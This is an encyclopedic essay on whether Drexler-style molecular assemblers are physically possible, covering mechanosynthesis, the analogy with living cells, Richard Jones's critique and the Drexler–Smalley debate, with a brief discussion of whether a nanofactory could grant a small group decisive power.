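# Molecular assemblers: whether physics and chemistry rule them out, and whether they would give a small group decisive power

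## What did Drexler propose, and what would count as ruling it out?

A molecular assembler is a hypothetical machine, far smaller than a living cell, that would build things by holding reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea from 1981 onwards. He called the wider technology "molecular manufacturing", in which very many assemblers build products large enough to see and handle. Later writers often call it "atomically precise manufacturing". Nobody has built an assembler, and scientists have disagreed for four decades about whether anyone could. Some who think it is possible worry that the first group to succeed might be able to overpower everyone else.

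The proposal changed a good deal along the way, and critics and defenders have often had different versions of it in mind.

### From designed proteins to a desktop factory

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could make smaller machines, which could make still smaller ones, down towards the molecular scale. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed building up from proteins instead. Cells already contain molecular motors, pumps and bearings, and Drexler argued that a chemist who could design new proteins could copy those parts and combine them into a device that positions reactive groups with atomic precision.

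Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein chain would fold, which was an obvious obstacle. Drexler argued that a designer doesn't need to predict this and needs only chains that do fold predictably. There are about 10^1300 possible chains of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be about 10^600 to choose from.

Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed a further step, using them to build tougher machines out of compact solids. These could run in a near-vacuum, at extreme temperatures, with reagents too reactive to survive in water. Nearly all of the later controversy is about this step, which the 1981 paper describes in one paragraph.

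In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, Drexler predicted that machines he called assemblers would bond atoms in "virtually any stable pattern" and build more assemblers. The book describes a stand-alone device. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), it has conveyor belts inside and a set of arms outside for building replicas of itself, and an advanced version might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. This version is also the basis for "grey goo", the scenario in which runaway replicators consume the Earth's resources. Drexler expected the technology to arrive within ten to fifty years, which means between 1996 and 2036.

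*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, is a technical book with a narrower aim. Its machines are made of diamondoid, a stiff, densely bonded material that is mostly carbon and has a structure like that of diamond. Stiffness, the force needed to push a part out of place by a given distance, matters because heat shakes a floppy part further than a stiff one. The machines work in what Drexler calls a "eutactic" environment, a sealed space in which the machinery controls the position of every molecule. The book's chapters run from physical principles through bearings, gears and computers to a complete manufacturing system, and only the last two deal with how to build such a system starting from existing tools.

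The book's performance figures made it famous. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by an American grant-making organisation, reproduces them. Each device performs more than a million bonding operations a second. The system assembles a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours), and a production system can double its capital stock in the same time.

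By the 2000s the standard picture was the nanofactory, a fixed, enclosed box, perhaps small enough for a desk, in which enormous numbers of these devices work together and none moves freely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler said that *Engines* had used a looser standard of proof than *Nanosystems* and covered a wider range of possibilities, and that people often took a criticism of one book as a criticism of the other. Drexler also disowned the "universal assembler", able to make any possible object, though the phrase appears in *Engines* as a section heading.

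In the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange of letters with Richard Smalley, a chemist and the best-known critic of the idea, Drexler wrote that the proposal "always has been" to position reactive molecules mechanically, not to manipulate individual atoms. This fairly describes the 1981 paper and *Nanosystems*. It fits *Engines* less well, because much of the language there is about placing atoms.

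### The chemistry

Two atoms that share a pair of electrons form a covalent bond, and pulling them apart takes energy. A convenient unit for this energy is the electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains in moving through a potential difference of one volt. Breaking a single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, and breaking a carbon–hydrogen bond takes about 4.3 eV.

Heat also supplies energy, at random. At room temperature the characteristic thermal energy is about 0.026 eV, and breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 140 times that. The odds of heat supplying a given amount of energy fall exponentially as the amount rises, so the chance of it breaking the bond is something like one in 10^61 at any given moment. Heat will therefore not shake a finished piece of diamond apart, but it does make a tool wobble, and a wobbling tool may touch the wrong atom.

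A radical is an atom or molecule with an unpaired electron, and most radicals react readily with whatever they touch. This is useful at the tip of a tool but can cause unwanted reactions anywhere else. Bare crystal surfaces are also reactive, because atoms at the surface have fewer neighbours than those inside and are left with unused "dangling" bonds. Chemists can cap these bonds with hydrogen, a process called passivation, to make the surface much less reactive. Removing one hydrogen atom then opens a single reactive site at a known position.

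The scanning tunneling microscope (STM) holds a fine probe within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. The current changes about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre the gap widens or narrows, so the microscope can show individual atoms. A stronger pulse can knock a hydrogen atom off the surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how an STM placed two-carbon fragments at chosen sites on passivated silicon.

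### One carbon fragment's path through a nanofactory

A 2005 film that Drexler made with the animator John Burch shows a desktop nanofactory whose main raw material is acetylene, a gas whose molecule consists of two carbon atoms with a hydrogen atom at each end. The captions in Nanotechnology Now's *John Burch* describe the acetylene's path from the inlet pipe to the finished product.

The factory first has to sort its feedstock, because a molecule of the wrong kind could react in the wrong place. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes the standard design, a rotor with 12 pockets around its rim, each of which binds one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up its molecule on the side facing the outside solution, the rotor turns, and the pocket releases it on the inside.

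In the film, a wheel then brings the purified acetylene to a molecular tool, a molecule designed to hold a reactive group and transfer it to a chosen site. The acetylene bonds to the tool, and another wheel strips off the hydrogen, leaving two bare carbon atoms on a handle. These atoms are very reactive, but they can react only with what the machinery brings to them. Freitas and Merkle describe the same approach in one of Drexler's earlier designs, where the raw material can be stable in solution because the machine makes it reactive only inside the inert enclosure.

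Next the mechanism presses the tool against a small block of diamond, and the carbon atoms bond to the block. When the tool pulls back, its bond to the carbon must break while the carbon's bonds to the block hold. The block is now two atoms larger, and the tool is recharged. This is mechanosynthesis, chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines where a bond forms or breaks. It could be very fast. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Drexler gave the example of a conveyor carrying parts one nanometre apart at ten centimetres a second, which gives about 100 million reactions a second.

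Even so, a single device is too slow to make anything visible. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) calculated that one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. The solution is to run huge numbers of devices side by side and join their products in stages. In Phoenix's design, each device makes a cube 200 nanometres wide, and machinery joins the cubes eight at a time, doubling the width each round. About 18 rounds give a block five centimetres across. A tabletop factory makes eight such blocks in a cycle, which by the same arithmetic takes around 10^17 devices.

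Only part of this has been worked out. According to KurzweilAI's *Drexler's Nanofactory Design Animation Now Available as Streaming Media* (2005), Drexler said that quantum chemistry software had verified the reactions "at critical places in the design". The film shows a layout with calculations behind some of the steps, which is well short of an engineering drawing. Phoenix, who is sympathetic to the project, had already pointed out that each station in the belt-and-wheel mills of *Nanosystems* performs only one operation, and that nobody had worked out how many stations a factory would need to make all of its own parts.

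### Four claims that people run together

"Molecular assemblers are possible" can mean any of these:

1. *Positional chemistry is possible.* A machine can decide where a bond forms by controlling where it holds the molecules.
2. *Positional chemistry can build complex machines.* This takes a very long run of successful steps, enough different reactions to make edges, corners and sliding surfaces, and parts that keep their shape afterwards.
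3. *Such machines can form a general and fast factory.* It would have to make a wide range of large products in hours or days, which brings in heat removal, control, repair and the joining of blocks.
4. *The factory can copy itself.* Its range of products would have to include every one of its own components.

Evidence for one of these often does little to support the next. A tool that puts two carbon atoms on a silicon surface is direct evidence for positional chemistry but only weak evidence for a gearbox. Phoenix assumed a small programmable device that already does reliable chemistry and asked whether a factory would follow. Phoenix concluded that it would, but no complete design for the device existed, so the result is conditional on complex machines being buildable.

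The ability to self-replicate is also separate from the ability to make a wide range of products. A bacterium copies itself but cannot make a laptop, and a factory that makes laptops might still depend on an outside supplier for one of its own hard-to-make components. Freitas and Merkle report that the one-kilogram system in *Nanosystems* could replicate in about an hour if it can manufacture all of the components it contains. That condition is the fourth claim, and calculating the factory's production rate does not establish it.

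### Impossible, or only unproved

One working design is enough to show that a machine is possible, but anyone who claims it is impossible has to exclude every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. An impossibility claim therefore needs either a law of nature or a general argument that covers the whole class of machines. For example, conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines without anyone having to examine each design.

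An objection based on the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would, if it held, rule out all assemblers, because the principle applies to every machine. Nothing can have an exactly fixed position and an exactly fixed momentum at once, so perhaps no tool could hold an atom still enough. Drexler correctly replied that atoms are heavy enough for the effect to be small. For a carbon atom in an ordinary carbon–carbon bond, with a stiffness of about 440 newtons per metre, the quantum uncertainty in position is about 0.004 nanometres, which is too small compared with the bond's length of 0.154 nanometres to support the objection.

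A general argument can also be narrower than a law. A proof that any tool slim enough to reach a bonding site must be too floppy to hit it would rule out a large class of designs. But an argument only excludes what it covers, so a proof that no factory could copy itself in an hour would not rule out a factory that takes a year.

Drexler saw the advantage in this early. He wrote in 1981 that to deny feasibility would seem to require "some general principle precluding success", and that it was hard to see what the principle might be. This is a correct reply to people who call the idea impossible, but a much weaker argument that it will work. A long chain of steps can break no known law and still fail in practice because errors accumulate or a necessary reaction doesn't exist.

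*Nanosystems* specifies particular mechanisms and calculates how they would perform. This can establish a minimum for what later engineers could achieve, but only for the parts that the calculations cover. By Phoenix's account, the book's factory design includes estimates of mass, volume and replication time but leaves out the assembly operations, the robotics they require and the control of those robotics. There was no detailed route to a factory either. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who want to build one, dates the first comprehensive description of an experimental pathway to 2025. A missing design or route is a good reason to call feasibility unproved, but not to call the machine impossible.

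### What it would take to dominate

If the factory works, whether a small group that owned one could overpower everyone else depends mostly on economics, weapons and politics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". This requires much more than a frightening weapon. The United States, for example, did not rule the world from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

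For the owners of a nanofactory, three conditions would have to hold together:

- *Independence from others.* The owners must be able to keep producing after everyone else stops selling to them. A nanofactory still needs feedstock, electricity, cooling and designs for whatever it is supposed to make.
- *The power to defeat or disarm states.* Great wealth is not enough if a government can seize the building, and some governments have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.
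- *A lead that lasts.* Rivals may be close behind, or may steal the design, or may simply get hold of one working factory and copy it.

All three depend heavily on the factory being general, fast and able to copy itself. A slow machine that makes only diamond rods could be a major scientific achievement, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. Speed also affects how long the owners' lead has to last. If the factory doubles its capacity every few hours, they might need to stay ahead for only weeks, while a doubling time of a year would give other countries plenty of time to notice and respond.

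## Do living cells prove that such machines can be built?

Every living cell contains machines that build molecules from coded instructions. The best known is the ribosome, which makes proteins. It moves along an RNA copy of a gene, and each group of three letters in the RNA determines which amino acid comes next. A carrier molecule brings that amino acid, the ribosome holds it against the end of the growing chain, and the two bond. A bacterial ribosome adds about 20 amino acids a second. Cells also make their own ribosomes, along with everything else they need to divide.

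So programmable molecular construction breaks no physical law. *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 article by the British physicist Richard Jones, explains how Drexler extended this argument. Cells are made of soft, unpromising materials, and their designs evolved without foresight. Engineers can choose better materials and plan ahead, so he reasoned that they should be able to build much better machines.

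Cells prove that positional chemistry is possible, at least in the sense that a ribosome holds two molecules together until they react. They also show that molecular construction can produce complex machines, although proteins fold into shape by themselves rather than having their parts placed one by one. Finally, they show that a system can copy itself from simple raw materials, as the bacterium *E. coli* can in about 20 minutes.

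Living cells don't show that a general factory is possible. A ribosome's instructions specify the order of amino acids, of which there are about 20 kinds, and no such order produces a diamond gear or a copper wire. Jones raised this problem in an exchange on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded. According to the institute's *Debate with ‘Soft Machines’ continues*, he argued that general-purpose manufacturing is convincing only if there is a way to represent all material things, as a gene represents a protein. Cells also contain no diamondoid machinery, so any argument from cells to Drexler's later designs has to be an analogy.

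### Jones's reply

Jones thinks the analogy fails, and explained why at a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, which Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) transcribed in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*. Jones agreed that biology proves sophisticated nanoscale machines can exist. But the machines in cells are floppy, work in water and depend on the random motion that a mechanical engineer would try to suppress, so Jones does not consider them really mechanical.

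The difference shows up in the equations of motion. Ordinary mechanical engineering rests on Newton's second law:

F = ma

If a force F pushes a part of mass m, the part accelerates at a rate a. For a molecular machine in water, physicists use the Langevin equation instead:

ma = F − γv + ξ(t)

Here F is still the deliberate push, which might come from a motor or a chemical reaction. The term γv is friction, which grows with the part's speed v, and γ measures how strongly the water drags on the part. The last term, ξ(t), is a random force that changes from instant to instant because water molecules strike the part unevenly. The resulting jitter is Brownian motion. Friction and the random force both come from collisions with the water, so a designer can't get rid of one and keep the other.

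The mass term, which matters greatly for a car or a flywheel, hardly matters here. Heat typically moves a protein 10 nanometres across at about two metres a second. Friction takes away most of that speed in about eight trillionths of a second, so the protein coasts only about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of an atom's width. Meanwhile, the random force moves it by its own width in roughly a microsecond. Under these conditions, an object stops almost as soon as nothing is pushing it, and it drifts unless something holds it in place.

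Drexler would use materials stiff enough to resist random motion, but cells make use of that motion. Jones's main example was ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which carries energy around the cell. *Interactions Between Active Matters and Endogenous Fields* describes the enzyme's two main parts, which are linked by a rotating shaft. One sits in a membrane and lets protons through, and the other has catalytic sites that cycle through three shapes as they make ATP. Random motion alone can't turn a shaft steadily in one direction, but the flow of protons makes forward steps less likely to be reversed than backward ones. Jones put the enzyme's efficiency at over 95%.

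Muscle works in a similar way. Its motor protein pulls by changing shape, and Jones pointed out that collisions with the surrounding water move the protein from one shape to the other. The energy from ATP makes the cycle run in one direction. This mechanism requires a molecule that bends easily, so stiffness would be a defect.

Cells also use random motion for assembly. Surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, and evolution has shaped proteins so that the right ones fit and stick together. Random motion brings the parts together in many combinations until matching ones meet. Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, calls this self-assembly and treats it as a central design principle because it needs no machine to put each part in place.

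At Nottingham, Jones predicted a powerful form of advanced nanotechnology that either takes components from cells ("biokleptic") or applies cells' design principles to synthetic materials ("biomimetic"). According to Biostasis, a cryonics publication, Jones also leaves room for engineers to improve on biology.

### Shafts and rotors

J. Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at Nanorex, a company that made design software for molecular machines, used the same enzyme, ATP synthase, to argue the opposite. Hall said that it has a shaft that carries torque and what amounts to an electric motor, and that bacteria have propellers, whereas cats and dogs have no wheels and fish have no propellers. Because evolution produced this sort of machinery only at the nanoscale, Hall inferred that physics at that scale must favour mechanical engineering.

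Hall was right about the parts. Biologists describe the bacterial propeller's drive as a rotary motor too, although *What Physical 'Life Force' Turns Biology's Wheels?* (Wolchover, 2026) reports that they needed 50 years to understand it. Both motors are made of soft parts and rely on thermal motion. They show that rotation and torque are useful at molecular size, even with soft parts in water, but they don't show that stiff gears would work. There is also a simpler explanation for why larger animals don't have wheels. An animal would have to get blood and nerves across a freely spinning joint, whereas a molecular rotor needs neither.

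Jones's argument has a similar limit. It removes biology as evidence for stiff machines, but it isn't evidence that stiff machines would fail. The friction and random force in the Langevin equation come from the surrounding water, and the inside of a nanofactory is supposed to contain none. Jones accepted this at Nottingham, saying that his argument applied to a watery environment at about room temperature and that a vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero would call for different designs. Drexler's factory has a vacuum but runs warm, so its parts would still vibrate. How much that matters depends on the stiffness of particular parts, which can't be determined from general facts about cells.

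It's also unsurprising that evolution didn't produce diamond machinery, because cells live in water and change by small steps, each of which has to leave a working organism. Evolution didn't produce transistors either. Drexler didn't need to deny Jones's description of cells, and in *Motors, Brownian Motors, and Brownian Mechanosynthesis* (2009) he accepted that all known biomolecular motors are Brownian and that this suits soft machines.

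The two sides therefore disagree less than the debate suggests. The Foresight Institute summarizes Jones's position as being that diamondoid machines are at least theoretically feasible but not a practical path. In an interview quoted there, Jones said that scaling down mechanical engineering would be "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers think. Living cells can't settle that claim about cost and time, though they do give Jones's own preferred route a head start.

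### What people have built by the soft route

Hall also argued for stiff machines because people could design them. The inside of a cell is "outrageously complicated", Hall said, and humans aren't smart enough to design anything like it, but they can design bearings and gears. This was a good argument in 2005, but it is weaker now that machine-learning programs can predict how proteins fold and generate new ones to order.

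Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025), in *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, started from four amino acids whose arrangement was known to split a particular test molecule. Their software generated entirely new proteins to hold the four in position. Of the 35 designs they made, 32 worked and 34 stayed folded above 90 °C. Detailed structures of six designs from the project showed that the active sites were accurate almost to the atom. Drexler was right to expect, in 1981, that designers would be able to find chains that fold predictably.

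The enzymes are slow. The best one splits a molecule about every 28 seconds, which is still some five million times faster than the reaction without an enzyme. Other designed enzymes are much faster. Kamerlin (2025), in *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes*, reports about 100 reactions a second for a different test reaction, with an efficiency approaching that of natural enzymes. But an enzyme of this kind speeds up one reaction. Unlike a ribosome, it doesn't follow instructions to build a series of different products.

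Designing proteins that move is harder. In *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a three-legged protein called Tumbleweed that steps along DNA. Each foot grips its own kind of site on the DNA, and only when a particular small molecule is in the surrounding liquid. The researchers changed the liquid every seven seconds so that one foot let go while another could bind. The loose leg then drifted until it reached a site, which makes Tumbleweed the sort of Brownian machine Jones described.

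Tumbleweed took up to 11 steps of 16 nanometres each before falling off. In tests of foot placement, the foot landed at the intended site 65% of the time. From these results, Nilsson and colleagues calculated a speed of about 1.2 nanometres a second on a long track, whereas kinesin, a natural walking protein, covers several hundred nanometres a second. They built Tumbleweed from proteins that biologists already understood, partly because it is still difficult to design a protein with the right movements from scratch. Tumbleweed can't walk unless someone changes the liquid, so Trossmann and Höcker, in *Protein engineering*, class it as a "clocked walker" rather than a motor that runs by itself.

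DNA is easier to design with than protein because its four bases pair in a simple way. In DNA origami, a technique from 2006, a long strand, typically of about 7,000 bases, folds up when hundreds of short "staple" strands bind to chosen parts of it. Researchers mix the strands, heat them and let them cool. *Small Machines* (McEuen, 2012) describes how the technique's inventor, Paul Rothemund, used it to make billions of smiley faces, each about 200 nanometres wide, with its finest features at most a few hundred atoms across.

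The folding often goes wrong. In *Optimising DNA origami assembly by reducing off-target interactions*, Shirt-Ediss, Torelli and colleagues (2026) found that strands that could bind in many wrong places mostly failed to form the intended shape, even though every staple matched its target exactly. Strands with fewer such opportunities gave a higher yield in all four shapes tested: a triangle, a rectangle, a bundle of six helices and a tetrahedron. Choosing sequences carefully therefore helps, but no machine checks or corrects the parts during assembly. Larger objects need either longer strands, which tangle more easily, or a further stage in which finished pieces stick together, as *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains.

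DNA can also form moving parts that go to chosen positions. *Pushing the Frontiers* describes a DNA arm that Kopperger and colleagues built in 2018 on a platform 55 nanometres square. An electric field swings the arm between positions within milliseconds, and it can carry molecules or small particles. The arm achieves positional control in water, but it moves its cargo and doesn't form chosen bonds.

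The chemist David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester has built the closest thing to an artificial ribosome. Their machine is a ring-shaped molecule threaded onto a rod that carries amino acids in a fixed order. Each amino acid blocks the ring until the ring's reactive arm picks it up, so the ring collects them in order and joins them to a growing chain. *Efficient Assembly of Threaded Molecular Machines for Sequence Specific Synthesis* reports a version that added four amino acids in the right order. The chemists recovered 53% of the possible product and detected no chains with a wrong or missing unit.

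Each addition took about 12 hours in an early version, so a ribosome is nearly a million times faster. Leigh's group ran around 10^18 of the machines at once, but molecules are so small that this many can make only about a milligram of product. The rod serves as both the instructions and the raw material, so each machine is used up after making one molecule.

The group has nonetheless used a similar device to join a class of amino acids that ribosomes generally don't accept (De Bo, Gall and colleagues, *Sequence-Specific β-Peptide Synthesis by a Rotaxane-Based Molecular Machine*). This modestly supports Drexler's view that engineers needn't limit themselves to the chemistry that living things use.

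A different machine, from 2017, holds a molecule on a short arm and swings it between two sites, which lead to left-handed and right-handed products. It can make four products, typically in about seven steps. Reviewers quoted by the Foresight Institute said it "could be regarded as a molecular assembler", which is fair if an assembler is anything that positions molecules to control a reaction. But chemists have to add the right chemicals in the right order, as Leigh explains in the University of Manchester's *Scientists create world’s first molecular robot capable of building molecules*, and the machine can't copy itself.

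### From soft machines to stiff ones

Hall told the Nottingham audience that Drexler still preferred the biological route in his 1981 paper, with soft machines building the first stiff ones. If this worked, the soft machines people already have would be the early stages of a nanofactory.

Jones replied that soft and stiff machines come from completely different design philosophies and are "not really compatible". Part of the difficulty is that proteins generally need water to keep their shape and work, while the radicals on a diamond-building tool would react with water or with the protein holding them. Smalley pressed Drexler on a similar point about enzymes. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who works with scanning probes, thought the route through biology even less likely than building directly in a vacuum, and noted that nobody in the large scanning-probe community was working on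 it.

But the environments don't have to be compatible at the same moment, because a wet machine could make a part that someone later dries and moves into a vacuum. This requires a stiff material that forms in water, and there are several. Organisms already use proteins to grow bone and shell. *De Novo Proteins Template the Formation of Semiconductor Quantum Dots* (2025) describes proteins that never evolved but can guide the growth of tiny semiconductor crystals. In *Programmable Functional Silicification of DNA Origami Nanostructures*, Baptist, Guericke and colleagues (2026) strengthened folded DNA by coating it with silica, the main ingredient of glass. Other groups have used DNA as a template for metals and metal oxides, according to *Site-Specific In Situ Metallization of Wireframe DNA Origami for Reversible Fluorescence Switching*.

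These results weaken the claim that soft machinery can't make hard things, but they give much less support to mechanosynthesis. The DNA or protein determines where the solid grows and roughly what shape it takes, but ordinary chemistry in solution adds the atoms, without a machine positioning each one. A silica-coated beam is stiffer than bare DNA, but its surface lacks the atomic precision that a molecular bearing would need.

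Jones's worry about design methods has also held up fairly well. *Impact of solvent forces and broken symmetry* (2026) followed designed protein rods as they settled on mica, a flat mineral. The rods formed patterns that current design software doesn't predict, because the software leaves out forces from the layer of water on the mineral's surface. Anyone designing protein tools to work on a hard surface would have to account for the forces at this boundary.

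James Lewis of the Foresight Institute, who is sympathetic to Drexler's programme, conceded around 2014 that nobody had published a detailed path from soft nanomachines to machines that make and break covalent bonds with atomic precision, let alone to a nanofactory. Soft machines have improved since then, but none adds atoms to a solid at chosen sites. A single device that did so in water, many times in a row, would be much stronger evidence for Drexler's path than the ribosome is.

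## Did Richard Smalley show that the chemistry cannot work?

Richard Smalley was the most eminent scientist to call assemblers impossible. A chemist at Rice University, he shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms, and he campaigned for government funding of nanotechnology. His best-known attack on Drexler's idea is *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a short article published in Scientific American in September 2001. Smalley wrote in the subtitle that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

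Drexler and seven co-authors published a rebuttal later that year, and in April 2003 Drexler sent Smalley an open letter accusing him of misrepresenting the proposal. The dispute ended that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters: Drexler's from April, Smalley's reply, Drexler's answer and Smalley's last word. Smalley had argued in 2001 that there is too little room to control a reaction, but by the end of 2003 his main argument was that controlled chemistry needs water.

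### Fat fingers

Smalley started from a sound piece of chemistry. The electrons that hold two atoms together respond to every other atom nearby, so adding an atom to a structure disturbs its neighbours. Finney (2001), in *Re*, copied the main passages of the article to a mailing list, and Freitas and Merkle quote the number of atoms Smalley had in mind. Put together, the argument is:

1. In an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move in a coordinated way.
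2. To get the intended product, a machine must control every one of these atoms, and each atom needs its own manipulator.
3. Manipulators also consist of atoms, and the reaction site is only about a nanometre across, so there isn't room for them all.
4. Therefore, no machine can control a reaction well enough to put every atom in its place.

The third premise is right. Carbon atoms that aren't bonded to each other normally stay about 0.34 nanometres apart. Even if each finger narrowed to a single atom, only about nine fingertips would fit on a square one nanometre wide, and they would leave no space for the molecules that have to react.

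The first premise is also roughly right, though the number of atoms varies between reactions. Freitas and Merkle, who both signed the 2001 rebuttal, answer that many reactions have only two reactants. This doesn't contradict Smalley, who was counting atoms, because a reactant is a whole molecule. But it does count against the second premise, because a machine can fix one of the two molecules to a surface and hold the other with a single tool.

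Drexler put this more directly in the December exchange. The atoms in a molecule are "sticky", so they stay attached to their neighbours and don't need separate fingers to hold them, just as someone who turns a key holds only one end of it. But a molecule is less rigid than a key, and some of its atoms must bond to different atoms during the reaction, so it is reasonable to ask what makes them move in the right way.

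Smalley thought that only the machine could control the motions of the reacting atoms. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 newspaper interview, he told Pescovitz that a reaction critically involves 10 or 20 atoms and that each can move in three directions. A machine would therefore have to control as many as 60 separate motions.

The best reply came from Richard Jones, even though he doubts that Drexler's stiff machines are a practical goal. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines, Jones pointed out that nobody controls those motions in a flask either, yet ordinary reactions work. Smalley's reasoning would therefore rule out conventional chemistry too.

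Jones explained this with an energy landscape. Every arrangement of the atoms has an energy, which one can picture as a height. The starting molecules sit in one valley, the products sit in another, and the easiest route between them crosses a mountain pass. Other routes lead to unwanted products, but if they cross higher passes, heat rarely supplies enough energy for the atoms to take them. When two routes are otherwise similar,

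rate of wanted reaction / rate of unwanted reaction ≈ e^((E₂ − E₁)/kT)

Here E₁ and E₂ are the heights of the passes that lead to the wanted and unwanted products, and kT is the characteristic thermal energy, about 0.026 eV at room temperature. If the unwanted pass is 0.3 eV higher, the wanted reaction is about 100,000 times faster than the unwanted one, even with no fingers to guide the atoms. Jones added that fixing a reactant in place on a surface reduces the number of possible motions, which should make the problem easier.

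Two experiments also showed that a reaction doesn't need one finger per atom, since each used a single STM tip. Freitas and Merkle cite work from 1999 by Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, who carried a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bonded the two. Jones cites a group that joined two molecules of iodobenzene, a ring of carbon atoms with an iodine atom attached, into the double-ringed molecule biphenyl. But Jones notes that the biphenyl experiment took place at 20 degrees above absolute zero, presumably to stop the molecules wandering, and that the researchers had to inject and withdraw electrons through the tip as well as push the molecules together. These experiments therefore don't show that mechanical positioning alone works in a warm factory.

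Freitas and Merkle proposed a fallback in case tools prove too bulky to place very small molecules reliably. Chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods, and machines could join them. Smalley had already told Drexler that larger building blocks would make things worse, because each brings more atoms to control. That doesn't follow, since most of the atoms in a block hold each other in place. But the fallback still needs a reliable reaction at every join, so it reduces the amount of positional chemistry but doesn't eliminate it.

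The landscape argument also depends on the wanted reaction having the lowest energy barrier, which isn't guaranteed. A tool that presses a reactive carbon atom against a hydrogen-covered diamond surface might pull off a hydrogen atom instead of adding the carbon. Positioning prevents reactions at distant sites but doesn't always determine which of two reactions happens at the same site.

Smalley came close to this point in his last letter. He agreed that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Drexler had already argued that a designer could then choose different reactants, positions or products. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list". This is a much better objection than fat fingers, but it supports only the weaker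 conclusion that a short list would limit what an assembler could build. Nobody can tell how short the list is without studying particular reactions.

### Sticky fingers

Smalley's other objection in 2001 was that a tool has to bind an atom to carry it, and the same attraction will keep the atom on the tool. He wrote that it would "often be impossible" to release the atom in the right spot. A few lines later, he called both of his problems fundamental and said that neither could be avoided. That conclusion is stronger than his premise, because a problem that arises often may not arise in the cases an engineer would choose.

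When a tool delivers a carbon fragment to a surface, the fragment is briefly bonded to both. As the tool pulls back, the fragment stays on the surface if its bond to the tool breaks first, but comes away with the tool if its bonds to the surface break first.

Suppose that breaking the fragment away from the surface takes 0.5 eV more than breaking it away from the tool, a difference of about a seventh of the energy of a carbon–carbon single bond. The formula for competing reactions then gives rough odds of more than 100 million to one in favour of release at room temperature. The estimate leaves out other possible failures, such as the tool breaking in the middle or pulling an extra atom out of the surface. Still, it shows that stickiness is a matter of degree, and that a good tool holds the fragment firmly enough to carry it but less firmly than the surface does.

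A machine can also weaken its own grip. In 1998, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Walch calculated an example, which Merkle describes in Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*. Their tool ends in a carbene, a carbon atom with two electrons free to form new bonds, which is attached to the rest of the tool by a double bond. A double bond consists of a sigma bond, which lies along the line between the two atoms, and a pi bond, which forms where electron clouds overlap side by side. The pi bond survives only while the two ends stay lined up.

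In the calculation, the tool moves the carbene to a pair of bonded atoms on a diamond surface, and the carbon inserts there without crossing an energy barrier. The machine then twists the tool by 90 degrees. This breaks the pi bond, because the electron clouds no longer overlap, and leaves only the sigma bond holding the carbon to the tool. When the machine pulls, the sigma bond breaks and the carbon stays on the diamond. A chemist working with a flask of solution can't grip a molecule and twist it at the right moment, so in this respect mechanical control has an advantage over ordinary chemistry.

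Nobody had made this tool in 2003, and a calculation can miss a side reaction. But Smalley had said that release was a problem in principle, and one plausible tool is enough to cast serious doubt on that claim. Ho and Lee had already transferred carbon monoxide from the tip to the iron atom. Later experiments would have to test whether a tool can leave a carbon fragment on a solid surface.

Freitas and Merkle's other counterexample was the ribosome, which binds amino acids and releases the finished protein. It shows that stickiness doesn't prevent every molecular machine from working. However, ribosomes work in water, and by 2003 this had become Smalley's main complaint.

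### Enzymes and water

Before the December exchange, Drexler suggested that Smalley had already conceded. In *Toward closure*, a second open letter written in July, Drexler (2003) quoted statements from 1999 and 2003 in which Smalley spoke of building things "one atom at a time". These statements were weak evidence of a retraction, because people use the phrase loosely for any product with every atom in the right place, and ordinary chemistry could make such a product.

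Smalley then misread Drexler's April letter, which says that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need separate fingers for each atom. Drexler was comparing them only in that respect, but Smalley took him to be proposing tools that resemble enzymes. Smalley agreed that such tools could do precise chemistry, then asked where the enzymes would come from, whether there was a living cell somewhere inside the machine, and how the machine would detect when an enzyme needed replacing.

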